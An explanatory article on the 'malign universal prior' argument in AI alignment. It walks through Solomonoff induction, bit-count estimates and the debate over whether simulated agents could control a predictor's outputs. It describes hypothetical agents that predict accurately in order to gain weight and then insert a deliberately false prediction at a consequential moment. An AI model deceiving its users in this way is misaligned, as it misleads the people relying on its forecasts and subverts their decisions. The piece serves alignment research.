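# The Malign Universal Prior Argument and Its Reappearances in Alignment Research

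## What is a universal prior, and what would make one malign?

The malign universal prior argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting the next item in a sequence of data. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts by a weighted vote. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), argued that some of the short programs would simulate whole universes with intelligent inhabitants, and that those inhabitants could have the motive and the means to manipulate the predictions for their own ends. Researchers still disagree about whether the argument works and, because nobody can run Solomonoff induction itself, about whether it matters for any predictor that someone could build.

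### Priors and description length

A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. Bayesian updating revises these by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that the total is one. Suppose someone thinks a coin is 99 times more likely to be fair than to have two heads. Each flip that lands heads doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, because heads has probability 1 if the coin is two-headed and 1/2 if it is fair. After seven heads in a row, the odds are 128 to 99 in favour of the two-headed coin, though a single tail would rule it out.

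Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to choose the 99. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence with William of Occam's advice to prefer the simplest. Solomonoff kept all of these explanations but gave more weight to the simpler ones, meaning those that can be written as shorter programs.

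A program's length depends on the computer it is written for. The standard choice is a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, and a universal one can imitate any other when given the right program. A program's description length is the number of bits it takes up on the chosen machine. The description length of a string of data, called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, while the shortest program for the random digits has to contain the digits.

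### From program lengths to predictions

The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, gives a string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. (Only programs with no spare bits at the end count, so that padding a program does not enter it twice.) There is a more intuitive way to get the same number. Feed the universal machine random bits from a fair coin. The chance of tossing out one particular program of n bits is 2^(−n), so M(x) is the chance that a machine running on pure noise prints something that starts with x.

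*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) illustrates prediction with the string 0101. The odds that the next bit is 0 rather than 1 are the ratio of M(01010) to M(01011). These two values can add up to a little less than M(0101), because some programs print 0101 and then nothing more. Dividing each value by their sum gives probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose two programs, A of 100 bits and B of 110 bits, have both printed exactly the data seen so far. Their weights are 2^(−100) and 2^(−110), so the odds are 2^10 to 1, or 1024 to 1, in favour of A. If both programs print the next million bits correctly, the odds stay the same, because updating multiplies each weight by the probability that the program gave to the observed bits, which was 1 for both. The odds change only when the programs disagree. If A and B print different next bits, and no other program matters, M gives B's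 bit a probability of 1/1025. Once the bit is observed, the weight of whichever program was wrong drops to zero.

When hypotheses assign probabilities to bits instead of making definite predictions, the shift is gradual. If B had given probability 3/4 to each observed bit and A only 1/2, B would have made up its ten-bit handicap after eighteen bits.

Because M is a sum over programs, the weight of a prediction depends on how many programs make it as well as how short they are. A set of 1024 different 110-bit programs that all make the same predictions has as much weight as one 100-bit program. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* bases its whole account on this, and measures a hypothesis's plausibility by how likely random code is to produce it, counting every program that does.

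### The loss bound, and what it assumes

Most of the case for the universal prior rests on a property that goes by the name of dominance. Pick any computable source of data, meaning any process μ, random or not, whose probabilities a program can calculate. For every string x,

M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x),

where K(μ) is the description length of the source and c is a constant that does not depend on the data. Schmidhuber (2002) puts it as M exceeding any such μ, save for a constant factor. The proof is close to bookkeeping. Up to a constant, M equals a weighted sum over all computable sources (and some others); μ is one term in that sum, and a sum of positive terms cannot be smaller than any one of them.

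The inequality above limits M's total prediction error, measured by log loss. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that occurred incurs a loss of −log₂ q bits. The loss is zero for certainty in the right answer, one bit for a 50-50 guess, and about 6.6 bits for giving the truth one chance in a hundred. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string x, so M's losses add up to −log₂ M(x). Taking logarithms of the inequality then shows that M's total loss exceeds that of the true source by at most K(μ) bits, plus a constant, however long the data run.

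If the source is a 100-bit program with no randomness, M loses at most 100 bits in total, so it can assign the correct next bit a probability below 1/2 fewer than 100 times. The program's length limits the loss even when the data are very rich. *Learning Universal Predictors* gives the example of a fluid dynamics simulation, in which a program of N bits produces an endless stream and N limits the loss. Rathmanner and Hutter state that the expected sum of squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones stays below K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant.

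The limit applies to the total number of errors, not to when they occur. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a source that repeatedly outputs the same image of about a million bits. The total bound allows about a million errors. A refined bound, based on the source's description length given the data already seen, allows very few after the first showing, so nearly all the loss comes from learning the image the first time.

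The proof assumes realizability, meaning that the true source is among the hypotheses. For Solomonoff induction, this means the source must be computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption because they think any physical theory precise enough to use is a set of rules a computer could follow. The proof also assumes that the source μ generates data regardless of what M predicts. This second assumption is easier to break. If people act on M's predictions and a camera records what they do, the camera's data depend on M. A source that depends on M need not be computable, because M itself is not, so the guarantee no longer applies.

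M is uncomputable because no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually print x. One can estimate M(x) by running all programs in turn and adding each program's weight when it prints x. The estimate rises towards M(x), but one can never know how close it is. M also ignores running time, so a short program gets its full weight even if it takes longer than the age of the universe to run. Schmidhuber found this contrary to any intuitive notion of simplicity and proposed a "speed prior", which favours data that are quick to compute.

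There is also no single universal prior, because each universal machine has its own. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, someone could design a machine on which its complexity is 1. They call such machines pathological and ask for a "natural" one, though they concede that the field has no agreed definition of natural. One machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so description lengths on the two machines differ by at most the interpreter's length. This constant becomes negligible in the limit, but it can be large. Xu reports figures of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes for programs in different languages that run Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The shortest and longest differ by 720 bits, which means a factor of 2^720 in weight, a number with 217 digits.

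### A camera on a robot

Suppose the data come from a camera on a warehouse robot. A program that simulates physics from the beginning of time should contain a simulated warehouse and robot. The simulation alone produces no output, so to print the camera's data, the program must also specify what to read from the simulation and where.

One part of the program, the pointer, must pick out this camera, at this time, from everything else in the simulated universe. Another part, the bridge rule, must link the state of the simulated world to the robot's observations. It specifies, for example, what light intensity on a patch of the sensor counts as a 1 and what order the patches come in. The bits in both parts count towards the program's length, just as the bits in the laws of physics do. Choosing one item out of a million takes about 20 bits, and a universe has far more than a million places to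 put a camera. The program that does all this correctly, and so models the real source of the data, is the intended hypothesis, and the user hopes it will end up with most of the weight.

Someone who had built the robot would find the pointer unremarkable, because people put predictors on machines with cameras. The universal prior doesn't include this information, because Solomonoff induction is a Cartesian agent (a name that alludes to Descartes's division of mind from matter). Its hypotheses are about its own stream of data, as though it stood outside the world, and they don't account for the fact that a predictor has to be a physical object somewhere. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) notes that, as far as the prior goes, the observations could come from inside a star or from a random dust cloud, so specifying that the sensors are on a robot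 takes some bits. Wyeth came to take Christiano's argument more seriously because the prior does not assume that it is "running on a computer".

### Malign, inaccurate, ill-intentioned

In this debate, a consequentialist is an agent that chooses its outputs for their expected effects. The term is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. A prior is malign if consequentialists with goals unlike the user's largely control its predictions in important cases. The universal prior includes every program, so it includes some that simulate hostile agents. Whether it is malign depends on how much weight those programs have when someone is about to act on a prediction, not on whether they are included.

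*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* has a good example of an important case. A person will sit in a sealed room, think for a year and then write down the results. The users ask the predictor for that text now, so that they can benefit from the year's thought without waiting. The prior is malign if the predictor instead returns a manipulative message that an alien civilisation wrote to take over the users' system.

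A malign prior might still predict very well. Each falsehood it asserts with 99 per cent confidence adds 6.6 bits of log loss, so if the real source takes a thousand bits to describe, the bound leaves room for about 150 such errors. A predictor that gives 50-50 odds on every bit does badly on patterned data, but it isn't malign, because no one is steering it.

In Christiano's scenario, the malign behaviour comes from agents that evolve inside a program, not from bad intentions that somebody wrote into it. The program only sets out a universe's physics, its starting conditions and a rule for reading data out of it. The agents work out that their behaviour affects someone's predictions, and they decide to be accurate until lying benefits them. Xu considers the objection that a program that predicts correctly for N bits and then turns hostile must contain an instruction to turn, so it must be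 longer than the same program without the instruction, and the honest version should outweigh it. That would hold if the turn were a line of code, but the agents' decision adds nothing to the program's length. This answers the objection as it stands, but the argument still needs a universe that a short program can specify and that really does produce agents with the ability and the wish to do this.

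### Where the argument appeared

Christiano made the argument in a 2016 blog post. By mid-2017 enough people accepted it that *Some problems with making induction benign* could open by simply stating that the universal prior is malign, then turn to possible repairs. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists the main later posts. The first two are a set of "weak arguments" against the claim, from June 2018, and Vlad Mikulik's clarification of it a month later.

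In 2018 and 2019, researchers began raising the worry in the debate on inner alignment, which is about whether a trained model pursues the objective its training rewarded or a different one. Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* appeared in September 2019, and Xu's long write-up followed in October 2020. In 2021, the argument came up in work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its overseers cannot check. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single prior and gives up the cartesian viewpoint, appeared the same year. Its originator, Vanessa Kosoy, discussed it at length in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022).

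The dispute resumed in August 2024, when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, wrote that the argument had never made sense and asked whether the argument or the reader was at fault. David Matolcsi answered in November with a post presenting the argument as a special case of something simpler. Wyeth, until then a sceptic, partly changed his mind in April 2025 but still guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, was still editing the index page in February 2026.

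## How could simulated agents come to steer the predictions?

In the 2016 post, Christiano imagined that people in 2020 build a camera for an AI, update the universal prior on the camera's data and use its predictions to make decisions with large economic consequences. Christiano thought that agents in other universes would probably control the largest part of the weight behind those predictions. The reasoning goes like this:

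1. Short programs can simulate whole universes.
2. In some of these universes, consequentialists evolve and spread until they control much of what happens.
3. Some of them work out that the behaviour of their universe affects the universal prior.
4. They look for simple rules by which a program could read data out of their universe, and take control of the places those rules would read from.
5. There they write out data that someone in another universe is trying to predict, choosing cases where an important decision depends on the prediction.
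6. When a false prediction would get them something they want, they write that instead.

The agents' influence depends on how much weight the prior gives to the programs that simulate them. The argument therefore needs to show that these programs take fewer bits to specify than competing programs, as well as give a plausible account of what the agents would do.

### Why a detour can be shorter

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu uses a programming example to make it more plausible that the shortest way to predict one universe could be to simulate another. He invents a variant of Python that deletes every letter and digit in a program unless it appears ten times in a row, in which case one copy is kept. Text inside quotation marks is exempt. Most programs would become nearly ten times as long under this rule, but Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. A programmer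 can repeat each of those four letters ten times and put an ordinary Python program, unchanged, inside the quotation marks. For nearly any task, the shortest program in the new language is therefore an ordinary Python program run through exec. If the new language had security features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

Xu then considers how a program might predict what a person will type. It could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or our universe from the beginning. The universe probably has simpler starting conditions than Earth does, and running time doesn't count against a program, so the biggest simulation may need the least code, although it also needs a long pointer to find one keyboard. Another program could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and read the typing from that universe. If that universe has simpler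 laws and its inhabitants put the typing somewhere easy to find, this could be the shortest program. The other universe then serves as exec, and its inhabitants can alter the output.

Mikulik's 2018 clarification reduces the argument to the premise that, for some strings of data, a program containing a reasoner who decides to print the string is shorter than the intended program. Those strings then get most of their probability from the program containing the reasoner. Mikulik read Christiano's alien civilisations as one way to show that such programs exist, and thought a program could also specify a reasoner directly. Strings with long intended programs are most at risk, because a program containing a reasoner is more likely to be shorter. Mikulik doubted that this happens to most strings but found it plausible for some. Camera data are the standard example.

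### Universes that fit in a few bytes

Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only two to four internal states, and so very few rules, could probably run a universe hospitable to life. Xu estimates how many bytes it would take to specify a Game of Life universe and a way to read output from it. The shortest known program for the Game of Life is 6 bytes long and contains about 4 bytes of real information, according to a friend of Xu's who writes such programs for fun. Xu allows 8 bytes for the starting pattern, enough for a block of 8 by 8 cells, and 2 bytes for an output rule such as "read this cell every so many steps". The total is 14 bytes, which Xu rounds up to 16, and Xu considers 10 to 1000 bytes a reasonable range.

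The starting pattern is the least certain item. Xu notes that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever and that a pattern of 12 cells can copy itself in a variant of the game called HighLife, but both are far simpler than intelligent life. An 8-by-8 block has 2^64 possible patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Xu needs only one of them to lead to a civilisation, but nobody has shown that one does. The top of the range, 1000 bytes, allows far more patterns because it would cover a block of about 89 by 89 cells.

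Xu also takes the 6-byte figure from the most favourable of several programming languages. This matters less than it seems to, because some universes will have unusually short descriptions on whatever machine the user has chosen, and the argument needs only one of those universes, not necessarily the Game of Life, to contain suitable agents.

The inhabitants can work out the prior for themselves, so the program doesn't need to include information about it. They need to discover that their universe follows simple rules, and then realise that anything with simple rules has a sizeable share of the universal prior. Christiano thought human physicists would probably discover that our own universe follows simple rules within the next billion years. Many civilisations might never care about the prior. If only one in a thousand acts on it, the agents' weight falls by a factor of a thousand, which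 is equivalent to adding about 10 bits to the program. Christiano regarded 10 bits as a modest penalty.

### Finding a channel

An output channel is a rule for reading data out of a simulated universe. Xu describes, for example, a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control the output by moving iron. But this rule is so complex that the program has very little weight in the prior, so agents who wanted influence would look for simpler channels. In a grid universe that began with a single live cell, they might expect a short program to read that cell. They can also use many channels at once, which Christiano expected to take up only a small part of their universe.

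One of the "weak arguments" of June 2018 was that the simplest channels start at the first moment of time. By the time anyone evolves, the channel has output a vast amount of uncontrolled data, which won't match any camera's recordings. Christiano replied that the intended hypothesis has the same problem, because the camera didn't exist at the beginning of time either. Its program also needs a rule for when and where to start reading, and the agents' program can use the same kind of rule. It might start at a time given by an enormous number that is easy to write down. Another suggestion, from the discussion of Mikulik's post, was to start when a certain short sequence appears in a specified place, which would let the agents take as long as they liked before producing the sequence.

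Some channels might change too quickly for anyone to compute a prediction between one bit and the next. Xu answers that the agents could work out the whole message beforehand and broadcast it later. If that were physically impossible too, they would have to settle for the simplest channel they could control.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a 2021 critique that drew long replies from Christiano, raises a deeper difficulty. The inhabitants of a program can't see its output. For every program that prints a 1 when something happens in their universe, an equally short program prints a 0 when the same thing happens, so it is unclear how they could know which way they were pushing the prediction.

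Christiano answered that the agents write out the entire sequence the camera has recorded, followed by the one false bit, rather than trying to push a single bit. A program that reads their signal the wrong way round prints the whole sequence inverted, so its output immediately doesn't match the camera's recording and the program is ruled out. The surviving programs read the signal correctly and print the false bit as intended. The agents' ignorance reduces their weight, because many of their guesses about the channel will be wrong, but it doesn't make their influence random.

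It remains to compare how many of the short rules for reading data out of a universe land on a signal that a civilisation designed to be easy to read, and how many land on the memory of one particular camera, whose makers weren't trying to make it easy to read. Both fractions are small. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano suggested that agents could write their bits in star-sized clumps of matter or in the most energetic events in the universe, or build a quadrillion cameras. The original camera's one advantage is that it exists earlier in history, when the world has fewer interesting things for a rule to land on. Christiano thought this advantage was tiny. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement about the distribution of short programs, and neither side calculated the size of the advantage.

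### What the agents send

The agents don't know who will read their output. Christiano supposed that they would simulate many other civilisations, find the occasions when someone uses the universal prior to make an important decision, and collect the data used each time. They would then write out sequences drawn at random from this data, with more weight on the decisions they care about most.

This makes them good predictors on exactly those occasions. If data x really come from q, then for any other distribution r the average value of

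log₂ q(x) − log₂ r(x)

is zero or more, so no rival can expect a better log score than q. Averaged over all the important uses of the prior, the agents' share of the weight can therefore be expected to grow as data come in. They achieve this by giving up on everything else. As Xu notes, no predictor can beat the universal prior on all possible strings, but the agents have no interest in predicting a universe without life or a decision that doesn't matter.

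The result depends on the agents' ability to produce q, or something close to it. Christiano conceded in 2018 that they might not be able to. If matching the data requires an exact simulation of another world's history, that might take too much computation, and the prior could be benign once updated on real data. Christiano added that small universes might not matter much, since only the largest ones need enough computing power to run the simulation.

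The false bit at the end adds nothing to the program's length, because the agents choose it. The program runs a simple grid universe and reads one cell at intervals, and the agents who control that cell produce both the accurate predictions and the false bit. A short program can produce something complicated along the way, so a manipulative program need not be longer than an honest one. Christiano compared the opposite view to arguing that the shortest program for the universe must be longer than the shortest program for Earth in 1997, because simulating the universe includes simulating Earth in 1997.

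A civilisation that lies about the next bit loses its weight as soon as the real bit arrives, so each of its programs can lie only once. Christiano also expected some civilisations to keep predicting accurately forever, and their weight counts in favour of the true prediction.

### The count in bits

Suppose the intended hypothesis takes L bits and the agents' program takes A bits. If the agents chose which data to output by drawing from the universal prior, they would pick the camera's data with probability about 2^(−L). Their program would then give the camera's data a weight of about 2^(−A) × 2^(−L), which puts it A bits behind the intended hypothesis.

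The simulated agents make up their disadvantage of A bits by ignoring some of the data streams. If the streams they keep have a fraction f of the prior's weight, they can write out each one 1/f times as often, which gains them log₂(1/f) bits. They catch up when this gain equals A.

Part of the saving comes from the anthropic update. Agents whose universe is simple on one kind of universal machine have little influence over people who use a different kind, so they can ignore those people. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Xu also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough to try to influence, which saves another 10 bits. The intended hypothesis gets neither saving, because its pointer has to specify the camera whether or not anything depends on the camera's data.

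| Item in Xu's estimate | Bits |
|---|---|
| Cost of a universe with agents and an output channel (10 to 1000 bytes) | 80 to 8000 |
| Saving from the anthropic update | 20 to 30 |
| Saving from ignoring unimportant decisions | about 10 |
| Shortfall | 40 to 7970 |

On these figures, the agents are 40 bits behind the intended hypothesis even in the best case, which gives them about a trillionth of its weight. Xu still thinks it quite likely that they control a non-trivial share of the prediction, so the rest of the saving has to come from another source.

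The agents' advantage most likely comes from the pointer, the rule for where in a universe to read data. Xu's fractions count universes and decisions, but a rule that reads from an arbitrary place will almost always find rock, gas or empty space rather than a sensor that feeds a decision. The agents can skip these places because they can see which data people rely on in the worlds they simulate. In the 2018 discussion of Mikulik's post, a defender of the argument estimated the benefit at about log₂ of a quadrillion, or 50 bits, for a robot's camera compared with any other place on Earth. This already includes the restriction to important decisions. Together with the anthropic update, it saves 70 to 80 bits, about as many as it takes to specify the simplest universe in Xu's range.

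Earth is also a very small part of the universe. The observable universe has a volume of around 4 × 10^80 cubic metres, so specifying one cubic metre takes about 268 bits. If the agents save most of those bits, the saving exceeds the 128 bits needed to specify Xu's 16-byte universe, but not the 8,000 bits needed for a 1000-byte one. The outcome depends on how few bits a program needs to find the important places without help from agents.

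### The megabyte

Xu reaches the same conclusion by a different, less convincing argument. Anyone who uses the prior for an important decision will already have updated it on a lot of data. Xu estimates that these data contain at least a megabyte of information about the situation, including that someone is using the prior, that the decision matters, and which universal machine is involved. Programs that fit the data must then be at least a million bytes long. Specifying a universe with agents takes at most 1000 of those bytes, which leaves nearly a million to specify agents who want to influence this particular decision.

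A commenter objected that the agents are competing with the intended hypothesis, not with the raw data. In an orderly universe, that hypothesis is much shorter than the data. For example, a camera can record terabytes of video of a world whose laws fit on a page.

Xu replied that the megabyte was meant to be the description length of the data, not their raw size. Xu also thought it made little sense to say that the agents compete with the true explanation, just as it makes little sense to say that the exec version of a program competes with the plain one. But the agents and the true explanation do compete in the universal prior, because their relative weight determines the prediction once they disagree. Elsewhere in the same post, Xu says that the agents' universe only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

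The correction about description length doesn't settle the question either. If the intended hypothesis is a megabyte long, L is about eight million bits, but L appeared on both sides of the count above and cancelled out. A long intended hypothesis helps the agents only if they can find the data without needing those bits themselves. Xu's fractions suggest that knowing the machine and the importance of the decision saves them 30 to 40 bits. Xu gives no reason to think they would save millions, and admits the estimate has "some cart-horse issues".

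### A rival without agents

If the agents' advantage comes from concentrating on important data, a program containing no agents could perhaps do the same. It would search possible worlds for data that matter to someone's decision and print them, each with a probability set by the universal prior. Christiano considered this in 2016 and thought such a program would be too long, because it would have to define the universal prior. Even a simple interpreter for a language, written in that language, is much longer than the simplest universes.

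The critic in the 2021 exchange disagreed, estimating that the agents' route would take 96 bits and the direct search 30. The 96 bits are made up of 18 for a universe in which the agents evolve, 18 for an output channel that has not yet started printing, 40 for guessing the channel correctly, 15 for deciding to send data of the right kind and 5 for deciding to lie at the end. If this is right, the intended hypothesis still loses, but to the direct search, which never switches to deliberately false predictions.

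Christiano objected that the comparison was uneven. If a program of about 30 bits can search all possible worlds for important predictors, another short program should be able to search them for signals that agents have planted. That program would replace the first three items on the critic's list. Planted signals should be easier to find, because the agents can make them as obvious as they like. Christiano also thought 20 bits was a lot for the last two items, since it implies that only one civilisation in a million would attempt this.

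The critic accepted that the change would save a significant number of bits, lowered the figure for guessing the channel from 40 to 25, and guessed that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other, down from a gap of 66 bits a few rounds of comments earlier. The critic's original ranges already allowed either result, since the low ends for the agents' route add up to 47 bits and the high end for the direct search was 100. These estimates are too uncertain to support much confidence about which route takes fewer bits.

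### A planet and its copies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in these debates, gave a version of the argument that avoids most of the problems with channels. Dai offered it in the exchange that led to *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, in reply to the objection that a belief in simulators only makes a theory longer unless it helps to explain something.

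Dai imagines a planet called Predictoria, whose inhabitants use the universal prior, and a civilisation called Adversaria in another universe with the same laws of physics. Adversaria has colonised its universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Each is a full-scale physical reconstruction with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. The shortest programs for the real planet and for one of the copies have these lengths:

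real planet: K(P) + K(S₁ given P) + pointer to Predictoria

copy: K(P) + K(S₂ given P) + pointer to one reconstruction

Here P is the laws of physics, and S₁ and S₂ are the starting states of the two universes. K(P) is the same for both. S₁ and S₂ should take about the same number of bits to describe, because Adversaria, its technology and its plans all develop from S₂ by ordinary physics and need no description of their own. The pointers should also be about the same length, since each picks out a planet in a large universe. That gives each copy about the same weight as the original, and a trillion copies together have about the same weight as a single program 40 bits shorter.

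Few civilisations may ever become like Adversaria, and that rarity has to be deducted from the 40 bits. If one in a thousand does, the deduction is about 10 bits and the copies still win easily. Wyeth adds that a complete theory of a simulated Predictoria also has to specify when Adversaria interferes, but the moments worth interfering with tend to be easy to describe.

Unlike the agents in Christiano's story, Dai's simulators don't have to guess how some program might read their universe, because any rule that would find the camera on the real planet would presumably also find its copy on a reconstructed one. But they do have to reproduce the planet's whole history accurately enough for the camera data to match, and Christiano had worried in 2018 about the resources this would take. To save resources, Dai suggests that after a moment has passed without interference in the real Predictoria,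 Adversaria can shut down the copies in which it did interfere and start new ones from the current state, so that the total weight of the copies doesn't shrink over time.

### Would they bother?

The agents have reason to care how much computation this takes, even though the prior doesn't penalise it. The 2018 critic thought they might prefer to use their computing power for something they valued directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves. Xu replies that they need to do the work only once to be able to influence a great many universes, and that civilisations with far more computing power than ours might find it easy.

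Agents with different goals would also try to influence the predictions in different ways. If their efforts cancelled out, none of them would have much reason to try. Xu gives two reasons to doubt that they would cancel out. A program's weight falls so steeply with its length that the simplest civilisation may outweigh all the others, and different civilisations will care about different decisions. Even if a hundred civilisations had equal weight and wanted different outcomes for the same decision, they could agree that each would act with a probability of 1 per cent, and each could expect a hundredth of the gains.

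Simulated agents lose little influence over the prediction by acting only some of the time. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano gave the example of agents with a thousand times the weight of the intended hypothesis, who control 99.9 per cent of the prediction. If they act with a probability of one half, they have five hundred times its weight and still control 99.8 per cent.

Christiano had another reply to the claim that competition between manipulators would make the prior safe. If few agents are manipulating the prior, each can gain a lot of influence, so more will join in. If there are so many that joining is no longer worth the effort, the prior is already malign. This is a good answer, because a user whose predictions come from many competing manipulators still isn't getting them from the intended hypothesis. But it assumes that agents have a reason to start manipulating the prior in the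 first place.

Mikulik's main doubt was of this second kind, and concerned why agents would spend resources on the prior when hardly anyone would use it in its true form. Xu makes the related point that nobody gains by manipulating the prior if every civilisation concludes that it is malign and refuses to use it. This argument would fail if some civilisation had so much computing power that it began making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as someone thought of the idea.

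Xu also describes a defence for people who want to use the prior. They could let precise details of their own history determine which universal machine they use. Agents who couldn't reproduce that history wouldn't know which machine to expect, and would lose the 20 to 30 bits of the anthropic update. The defence fails if the agents can simulate the history, or if civilisations that are simple on different machines cooperate.

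By 2021 Christiano considered the count of bits "a blow-out" in the agents' favour and was mainly unsure about their motives. A real predictor would reason about the programs in the universal prior rather than run them all, so it would think about a civilisation in one of them without simulating it step by step. The agents gain by manipulating their output only if the predictor's conclusions depend on what the agents would actually do. In the exchange Christiano acknowledged that neither side had dealt with this question, and expected it to be the main point of disagreement for many people.

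## Is this a fault in the prior, or a sound reason to think one is simulated?

If the bit count favours the agents, then most of the prior's weight, given the camera's data, goes to programs in which someone is staging the data and may soon change it. A user could conclude that the prior is flawed and that hostile agents are exploiting it. Or the user could conclude that they are probably in a simulation, in which case a forecast of interference is reasonable and nobody has deceived them.

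Wyeth used to see the argument as a sound reason to think one is simulated. He thought the universal prior handled evidence properly, so if it gave weight to simulators who might interfere, its user should too. He therefore considered the supposed attack "not really an attack at all".

Dai's planet Predictoria illustrates why a forecast based on being simulated can seem sound. Suppose Adversaria interferes in all trillion simulated copies of the planet at the next important moment. A predictor that forecasts interference is then right on a trillion planets and wrong on one. An inhabitant who knew about the copies and couldn't tell which planet was theirs would make the same forecast.

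But the inhabitant has to accept the prior's weighting of universes. A commenter on Wyeth's post described the simulators as offering a trade. The trade is fair if the prior weights universes correctly, but if it gives too much weight to universes that are a few bits simpler, simulators with a better prior can exploit the error. More data won't correct it, because the copies match the data until the simulators interfere.

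The usual argument for the universal prior doesn't show that its weights are correct. The loss bound holds as long as the true source gets nonzero weight, and it would also hold for many other sets of weights. Someone can therefore use the prior because it lets them learn quickly, without believing that a universe 20 bits simpler than ours is a million times more likely to be where they live. For that user, a confident forecast of interference is an unwanted side effect.

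### Surprised to be inside a robot

Wyeth changed his mind after a conference on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, where he discussed the argument with Demski, Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat's explanation finally persuaded him that the prior makes a specific mistake by ignoring that a predictor has to be somewhere in the universe.

To see how the mistake could help the agents, suppose, with invented numbers, that a universe has 2^200 places from which a program could read data, and that 2^60 of them are sensors attached to predictors. The intended hypothesis needs about 200 bits to pick out one sensor, while agents who care only about predictors need about 60. The agents save 140 bits, enough to specify a universe and an output channel that together take 17 bytes. If a reasoner assumed from the start that it was a predictor, the intended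 hypothesis would also need only 60 bits, and the agents would have no saving to offset the bits needed to specify their own universe.

This correction weakens Dai's version less, because the copies of Predictoria have predictors on them too. Taking the predictor for granted shortens the pointers to the real planet and to the copies by the same amount, and the copies still outnumber the original by a trillion to one. A reply under Wyeth's post denied that a civilisation gets a trillion times the weight by running a trillion simulations instead of one. Whether it does depends on the length of the pointers, because all the pointers within one universe share a fixed total weight. If a single simulation already has a short pointer, and so a large share of that weight, adding a trillion copies mostly divides that share among them. If its pointer is as long as an ordinary planet's, each new copy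 adds about as much weight as the first. Dai assumed the second case when he made the pointers to the copies as long as the pointer to the original.

Wyeth compares the argument to one for God that might be made by someone who believes mind and body are separate. This person reasons that it seems unlikely they would be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in them, and they had better find out what He wants. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists". He had assumed that Occam's razor ruled out this argument, and that Solomonoff induction would reject it for the same reason. But while a person can answer that only a thinker could ask the question, Solomonoff induction can't use that answer, so finding itself on a robot counts as a coincidence that needs explaining.

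Kosoy, who discussed bridge rules and malign priors together on AXRP, wants to remove bridge rules from hypotheses. But not everyone who worries about the argument blames the prior's peculiarities. Xu called the prior "very strange", and one reviewer considered this description the main weakness of Xu's post because it suggested that the danger came from a distorted model of reasoning.

### What the simulators would need

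Accepting that the prior makes a mistake didn't convince Wyeth that anyone could exploit it. He reduces the question to whether Adversaria's laws of physics take more bits to describe than a pointer to the predictor's planet. He isn't sure, but thinks the pointer can't take many more bits than the physics. Intelligent life pervades Adversaria, so a program that contains its physics needs few extra bits to specify intelligence, and that makes an inhabited planet easier to pick out. He then lists what else has to be true of Adversaria:

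- It must be simple to describe.
- It must evolve intelligent life. If a program had to contain a definition of intelligence, it could use the definition to point at the predictor directly and leave Adversaria out.
- Life must probably evolve fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Wyeth credits Demski with noticing this.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about acausal influence, meaning influence over universes with which they have no physical contact.
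- They must have enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other civilisations that have the same idea. This could be hard, because none of them can compute the universal prior and so none can work out exactly what the others will do.

Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria would need far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's predictor also has to be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

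The requirement about timing looks weaker than the others. Wyeth thinks that simple ways around it tend to require a definition of intelligence, but a program that waits for a short marker sequence in a fixed place doesn't need one. The requirement that agents care about other universes is more serious, and Wyeth suspects that such caring rests on a philosophical mistake. *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* (Wyeth, July 2025) argues that agents who try to succeed across all universes are not the ones who gain power fastest in their own. If so, agents with no interest in Predictoria would end up controlling most universes. The malign prior argument needs only some exceptions, but each additional rare condition takes more bits to specify.

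Wyeth concluded that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed" but that Adversaria starts with no overwhelming advantage and loses weight over time because important moments become rarer. He also pointed out that Solomonoff induction is right, in a sense, to assign a low probability to being inside a robot, because it can't run in our universe. A real robot would use an approximation, to which the argument might not apply.

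### An honest oracle and a war

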